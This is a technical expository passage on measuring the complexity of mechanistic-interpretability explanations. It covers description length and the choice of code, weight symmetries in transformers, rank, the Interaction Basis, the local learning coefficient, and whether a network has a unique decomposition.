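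Unlike ordinary compression, surprise accounting has to explain why a circuit produces its outputs. Alice could send all 256 outputs as "always TRUE", which is short and accurate but gives no reason why this particular circuit behaves that way. In ARC's method, the circuit is fixed and the explanation must show what about its gates makes the result unsurprising.

ARC also helped test the idea on the largest-number transformer, where a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were. But an estimate can be wrong if there is structure nobody has noticed.

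### How much depends on the code

Each of these totals depends on a convention. In its example, ARC assumes that ANDs and ORs are equally likely, so noticing the final OR takes one bit. If three-quarters of the gates in such circuits were ORs, it would take only 0.4 bits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* notes the considerable freedom in specifying a two-part code.

The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which *Meaningful Information* states for the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing the programming language adds at most a constant to that program's length, however complicated the object is, because the new program can begin with an interpreter for the old language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves a similar result for universal two-part codes, whose shortest messages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the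 data.

This is reassuring for a large body of data, but much less so for a circuit. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, the theorem allows a 95-bit explanation and a 700-bit explanation to swap ranks. The theorem also concerns codes that can exploit any computable pattern, and no algorithm can always find the shortest message in such a code. Grünwald distinguishes this ideal form of MDL from the practical form, which uses simpler codes. A convention such as 8 bits a weight belongs to the practical form, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

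Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, accept this dependence and define complexity relative to an observer, who assigns a cost to each kind of building block. They compared classifiers of handwritten digits under two such assignments:

| Classifier | Parameters | Nonlinear operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 7,850 | 10 | 91.8% |
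| Classifier that looks for 98 image patches | 990 | 100 | 92.2% |

The second classifier is about eight times simpler by parameter count but ten times more complex by number of nonlinear operations. The parameter total of 990 is ten weights for each patch plus ten constants. It leaves out the pixels in the patches, so counting this way assumes the reader already has them.

Bushnaq and colleagues faced a choice of this kind when they used MDL to group subcomponents into larger components. Their formula penalizes both the number of groups and the complexity of each group, and a constant sets the balance between the two penalties. They say that they did not tune this constant carefully and that their groups may not be the best available.

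Agreeing on a code in advance and checking whether reasonable changes to it alter the ranking is a better defence than the invariance theorem. In the animal classifier example, the third description has fewer wires and fewer weights than the second, so it is shorter however many bits the code uses for each. It is shorter than the single matrix only if a box or wire takes less than about 75 bits. That is well above what a box or wire should need in such a small diagram, so this ranking is fairly secure too. The ranking of 26 heads against 200 neurons is not secure, because it reverses when the reader no longer has the weights.

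### Short descriptions that are hard to understand

Even if everyone accepted the same code, it would measure an explanation's length, not how well it helps a reader understand the network. If training is exactly reproducible and the reader has the training text, a training script and a random seed specify every weight in a network. Such a script might take tens of thousands of bits, far fewer than the weights of 26 heads, but it doesn't explain how the network completes a sentence. Description length also doesn't count the work of decoding a description. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power, and point to newer measures for readers with limited capacity.

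One remedy is to restrict which messages count as explanations. Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, meaning that a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the results. A dictionary with a linear decoder qualifies because each feature adds its own vector. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but a reader might then have to consider every combination of features. The requirement rules out the worst cases but doesn't show that the remaining features are meaningful.

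What the message describes also matters. Sparse autoencoders give short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition gives short descriptions of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens at the nonlinearities, and they call the description length of the active weights only a proxy for this.

A shorter description of a network is not always easier to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues hold that compressing it improves the explanation only if this saves more bits of representation than it adds in interpretation. They conjecture that capable networks rely mostly on patterns that people can understand, so they argue that shorter descriptions are often easier to interpret too. They also suggest building this expectation into the code by giving shorter strings to the sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical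 descriptions that people are likely to find easier.

If the code ranks descriptions in exactly the order of how hard people find them to understand, every compression improves the explanation. That condition is the hardest part to establish, and it would have to be tested on human readers. The calculation for the animal classifier doesn't test it, because it uses a simple encoding that isn't designed to reflect human difficulty.

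## Whether any measure is independent of the basis

Many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs. If a circuit's reported size changes when the weights are rewritten in an equivalent form, that size depends partly on notation. Only some counts stay the same under such rewriting. Researchers have also proposed measures designed to stay the same, though a measure that doesn't depend on notation can still reveal little about how the network works.

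### One map with sixteen weights or one

Consider a linear map on vectors with four entries,

$$W = uv^\top, \qquad u = v = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

Every entry of $W$ is 1/4, so the map has 16 nonzero weights. It averages its four inputs and writes the average to all four outputs. The input $(4,0,0,0)$ gives $(1,1,1,1)$.

Now describe the inputs and outputs in coordinates rotated by

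$$R = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the new coordinates, the matrix becomes $RWR^\top$, which has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else because $Ru = (1,0,0,0)$. The same input becomes $(2,2,2,2)$, and the map keeps only its first entry, giving $(2,0,0,0)$. Rotating this back gives $(1,1,1,1)$, as before. The change of coordinates reduces the number of nonzero weights from 16 to 1, but the rank, the number of independent directions the output can take, stays at 1.

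A ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, limits this freedom. Suppose a ReLU follows the map, and $u$ is now $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, with two signs flipped. The map sends the input $(4,0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which the ReLU turns into $(1,1,0,0)$. It sends $(-4,0,0,0)$ to $(-1,-1,1,1)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0,0,1,1)$. In coordinates that put $u$ on the first axis, the two signals reach the ReLU as $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(-2,0,0,0)$. The ReLU leaves the first unchanged and sets the second to zero, so rotating back gives $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$, which are both wrong. No later matrix can recover the second signal, because nothing is left of it.

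The inputs can still be rotated, because the ReLU doesn't act on them. Rotating only the inputs reduces the 16 weights to four, one for each output.

With the original $u$, the rotation still works with the ReLU, because the four outputs always have the same sign and the ReLU keeps all of them or none. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neurons "synchronized" if they are always on or off together, and show that such neurons allow extra ways to rewrite the weights on either side. They don't expect exact synchronization to be common in real models. A nonlinearity therefore fixes the coordinates only to the extent that neurons behave differently from one another on the inputs the network receives.

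### What can change in a transformer

A transformer has three main kinds of exact symmetry, meaning changes to the weights that leave every output the same:

- *Rotating the residual stream.* The matrices that write to the stream and read from it can absorb a rotation. Most transformers divide the stream by its overall size before each block, which a rotation doesn't affect. They then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, so one first has to fold the gains into the next matrix. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the entries, and one can build this step into the matrices that write to the stream.
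- *Recoding the vectors inside a head.* A head's output depends only on the product $W_O W_V$ of its output and value matrices. For any invertible matrix $C$, replacing $W_V$ with $CW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O C^{-1}$ changes nothing. In GPT-2 small, $C$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, all free apart from the requirement that $C$ be invertible. The query and key matrices allow the same freedom.
- *Reordering the neurons.* An MLP block computes the same function if its neurons change places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them.

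Llama models allow fewer recodings of their queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the token's position. A recoding must preserve these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. For a head with 64 entries, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

Reordering neurons doesn't affect any of the counts. The table shows what happens to them under the first two symmetries and when a neuron is split in two.

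| What is counted | Rotating the stream | Recoding a head | Splitting a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, MLP blocks and component edges | same | same | same |
| Neurons | same | same | changes |
| Output coordinates | changes | same | same |
| Weight edges | changes | changes | changes |
| Dictionary features | same | same | same |
| Subcomponents | same | same | same |

The last two rows assume that the dictionary or decomposition is rewritten along with the network. A feature's direction $v_i$ becomes $Rv_i$, and a rank-one matrix remains rank-one. Retraining the dictionary or decomposition on the rewritten network might still produce different parts, since common training algorithms adjust each coordinate separately.

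Weight edges are the least stable unit. A random rotation of the stream would turn the weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues into a dense one with the same outputs, and the circuit for closing a string would no longer have only nine edges. Gao and colleagues could fairly reply that the existence of a sparse version is a fact about the model. A rotation of GPT-2 small's stream has only 294,528 adjustable angles, far too few to set most of the model's 85 million weights to zero unless those weights already have a special structure. But this reply supports a claim about the sparsest version of a network, not the stored version.

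### Splitting a neuron in two

The symmetries above keep the number of neurons fixed, but other changes that preserve the block's function do not. One is to replace a neuron with two copies, each with the original incoming weights and half the outgoing weights. Doing this to every neuron in a 200-neuron circuit gives a circuit of 400 neurons.

With a cut-off, splitting a neuron can instead lower the count. A neuron with a score of 0.8% would pass the 0.5% threshold that Arora and colleagues used for their Dallas circuit, but if it were split into two neurons with 0.4% each, neither would be counted.

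Heads can be split in the same way, so a head count, like a neuron count, is not a property of the function. The boundary between two existing heads can also be arbitrary. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues show that if two heads in one layer always have the same attention pattern, parts of their value vectors can be moved from one to the other without changing the output.

People who count neurons can answer that they are explaining a particular trained network, which is unlikely to contain exact copies of a neuron. If it did, the copies would be separate parts that a researcher could ablate one at a time. This is a good reason to count neurons when describing a network, but people who rely on it can no longer claim that the total measures how complex the computation is.

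### Rank

Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix on either side leaves its rank unchanged, so none of the symmetries above changes the rank. Splitting a neuron doesn't change it either, because the split only adds a repeated row or column.

The exact rank of a trained matrix is rarely informative, because small random variations usually make it as high as the matrix's dimensions allow. Researchers can instead compute an approximate rank by counting the singular values above a cut-off. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rotations leave them unchanged, but other invertible changes can alter them. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001 has an approximate rank of 1, but multiplying its second row by 1,000 raises this to 2. Recoding a head can change the approximate rank of the value matrix $W_V$ in the same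 way, but it leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged, so measuring the product avoids the problem.

Rank also doesn't measure the number of concepts. Under superposition, three concepts can share two dimensions, and a matrix that acts on those dimensions has a rank of at most 2. A rank-one matrix can also combine two unrelated mechanisms, as happened in some of the parameter decompositions.

### The Interaction Basis

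Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues propose a way to choose coordinates that doesn't depend on how the network was originally written. Their method, the Interaction Basis, uses two matrices for each layer:

$$G = \frac1n\sum_x f(x)f(x)^\top, \qquad M = \frac1n\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial f}^{\!\top}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector on input $x$, and $y_k$ is one of the network's outputs. $G$ records which directions the activations use, and $M$ records which directions affect the output. The method works in two steps:

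1. Drop the directions that the activations never use, and rescale the rest so that $G$ becomes the identity matrix.
2. Rotate to the eigenvectors of $M$, which don't mix with each other in $M$, and drop the directions that have no effect on the output.

Suppose someone applies an invertible linear map to the activations before the first step. That step makes $G$ the identity with or without the map, so the two versions can then differ only by a rotation or reflection. The eigenvectors of $M$ rotate or reflect in the same way, so the second step gives the same coordinates, apart from their signs. This fails only if two eigenvalues of $M$ are equal, because the directions that share the eigenvalue can still rotate among themselves.

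Unlike rank, this method gives a list of directions that a person could try to interpret. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that takes less compute and uses each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them.

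In all five small image classifiers, the method needed fewer connections between directions than PCA did to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. At each layer, it found a single direction that carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. Setting that direction to its average value for the correct category raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles.

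In transformers trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113), the new basis always needed fewer connections across the attention layer, but it needed fewer across the MLP layer in only three of five models.

In GPT-2 small, the method offered little advantage. With either basis, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the prediction loss rose by 0.1. The first four directions they examined represented the token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. The team thought features from sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret, and concluded that the method in its current form does not apply to large language models.

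One likely reason is that the basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. Another is that invariance guarantees only that everyone who applies the rule gets the same directions, not that those directions mean anything.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure of how many of a network's parameters matter. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. The local learning coefficient is

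$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\; \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

If $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, halving the allowed loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. It therefore takes $\lambda$ more bits to locate weights in the smaller region than in the larger one.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The low-loss region is a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the region is a strip with width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In simple cases like these, $2\lambda$ is the number of parameters that affect the loss, but $2\lambda$ need not be a whole number. For example, a loss of $w^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$, so $2\lambda = 1/2$.

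A smooth, reversible change of coordinates stretches volumes near $w^*$ by a bounded factor. This can change the constant in front of $\epsilon^\lambda$ but not the exponent, so $\lambda$ is unchanged under all the transformer symmetries above. For the four-by-four map, with squared error and inputs that vary in all directions, $\lambda$ is 8 in both sets of coordinates. All 16 weights count, including the 15 that are zero after the rotation, because changing any of them would alter the output. Low rank or many zeros may make a matrix easy to describe, but they don't lower $\lambda$.

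Splitting a neuron does change $2\lambda$, though by less than it changes the parameter count. For a neuron with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and a smooth nonlinearity, with loss measured as squared error from the neuron's original output, $2\lambda$ is generally 2. Splitting the neuron into two copies gives four weights. One combination of them adds nothing to $2\lambda$, because outgoing weight can move from one copy to the other without changing the output. Another adds only half a parameter, because raising one incoming weight by $\delta$ and lowering the other by $\delta$ changes the loss only in proportion to $\delta^4$. The other two combinations count fully, so the total is 2.5.

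### Adapting the coefficient to explanations

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues identify several problems with using $\lambda$ to measure a network's internal computation. Two networks can have the same average loss but compute different functions, and a real network is often not at a minimum of its loss. They therefore replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference from the original network's outputs. This loss has its minimum, zero, at the original weights.

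The limit also counts effects too small to matter. They suggest stopping at a chosen noise level $\epsilon$ and calling the result the effective parameter count, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\lambda_B(\epsilon)$, where $\lambda_B$ is calculated from the behavioural loss. For a loss of $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a very small $c$, this gives half a parameter at a coarse noise level and one parameter at a fine one. How to choose the level is an open problem. So a measure that is independent of coordinates can still depend on a researcher's choice of noise level, much as a description length depends on the choice of code.

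Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. The samples come from repeated small gradient steps with added noise. A parameter with a quadratic effect raises the average loss by about $1/(2n\beta)$, so it adds one half to the estimate.

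The sampling also includes a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained weights. Rotating the residual stream preserves these distances, but recoding a head with an arbitrary invertible matrix does not. The estimate therefore depends more on the basis than the quantity it estimates does.

### Measuring single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured one head by varying its weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. They did this throughout the training of a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks.

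The coefficients separated heads by what they do. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated pattern or matching brackets, ended training with lower values. Heads that memorise common token sequences had higher values, and in the second layer, the coefficient rose with the number of sequences a head had memorised. When the team grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed over training, the groups matched the types they had found by other methods. A head count treats all these heads as equal, while the coefficient gives each one a size that roughly matches the length of its description.

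Changing the data can reveal further differences between heads. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on computer code. Ablating that head worsened predictions most for punctuation and other syntax, which supports the idea that it had partly specialised in code.

These results are encouraging but come from a very small model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also warn that they can't check the estimates against true values in transformers. They trust the ranking of two heads more than the estimates themselves, and they rely on the whole curve over training rather than just the final value.

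The coefficients of a circuit's parts also can't simply be added to give the circuit's size. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues use the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ at the point $(0,0)$ to show how free directions can interact. With either parameter fixed at zero, the other can take any value without changing the loss, so each has a coefficient of 0 on its own. When both can vary, the loss rises unless at least one of them is zero, and the effective parameter count is 1. Two heads could interact in the same way. Even an accurate coefficient for every head would not show how the heads work together or what any of them does.

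### Explanations without a fixed level of detail

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues conjecture that a fully parameterisation-independent description of a network would need exactly $N_{\mathrm{eff}}(\epsilon)$ parameters. The length of such a description, if one were found, would be a natural measure of the size of the network's computation. This is one form of the hope that a network has a canonical decomposition, a single correct list of parts.

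Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a reason for caution. They ask when two networks have the same interpretation, meaning a simplified causal model that tracks the network's own computation. One might say that they do if their computations match at some level of detail, without specifying which. Sun and Toneva prove that this definition makes any two networks with the same outputs on a task equivalent, however differently they work. The proof has three parts:

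1. Both networks can be described as a single box that turns the input into the output. At that level, they are identical.
2. A third network could run both computations side by side and average the results. Each original computation is then a valid simplification of the third.
3. If each circuit has at least one variable that doesn't affect the output, a one-to-one translation exists between their variables. It works by packing all the remaining variables of one circuit into the unused variable of the other.

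The third part relies on translations that pack several real numbers into one without losing information. Researchers would not accept these translations because they can't be continuous, and requiring smooth or linear translations would rule them out. The first part doesn't need such translations, and it implies that if any level of detail is allowed, every network has an explanation with one part and therefore the same minimum size.

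Sun and Toneva therefore fix the variables, limit the permitted translations, and call two interpretations equivalent if the same set of networks implements both. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit. They then compare how easily a linear transformation can match a network's activations to those of its own variant and to those of the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

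One test of this used transformers that detect whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates. Networks built from different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other, compared with 0.01 between the sorting networks and those that looked for duplicates. So a comparison that ignores linear changes of basis can still distinguish algorithms, as long as the level of detail is fixed.

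Using the same method, Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models of different sizes handle indirect objects in similar ways. Earlier work they cite found that the larger models' circuits need more components even when the interpretation stays the same. The component count can therefore grow without any change in the algorithm.

### One size without one explanation

The theorem doesn't rule out a canonical decomposition. A rule such as "use the fewest parameters at this noise level" selects a level of detail, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But someone has to justify the rule, and several explanations may fit equally well even at a fixed level of detail.

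Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. Many different circuits inside it also computed XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, each algorithm matched the network's internal states perfectly in more than one place.

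These are tiny networks, and stricter tests might eliminate some of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. It could be enough for an explanation to predict what the network will do, or to allow someone to control it.

The minimum size of an explanation can be unique even when several explanations reach it. If ten circuits tie for the fewest neurons at 90% faithfulness under a given ablation, the minimum is the same whichever one a search finds. Researchers can seldom calculate this minimum, because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable for large networks.
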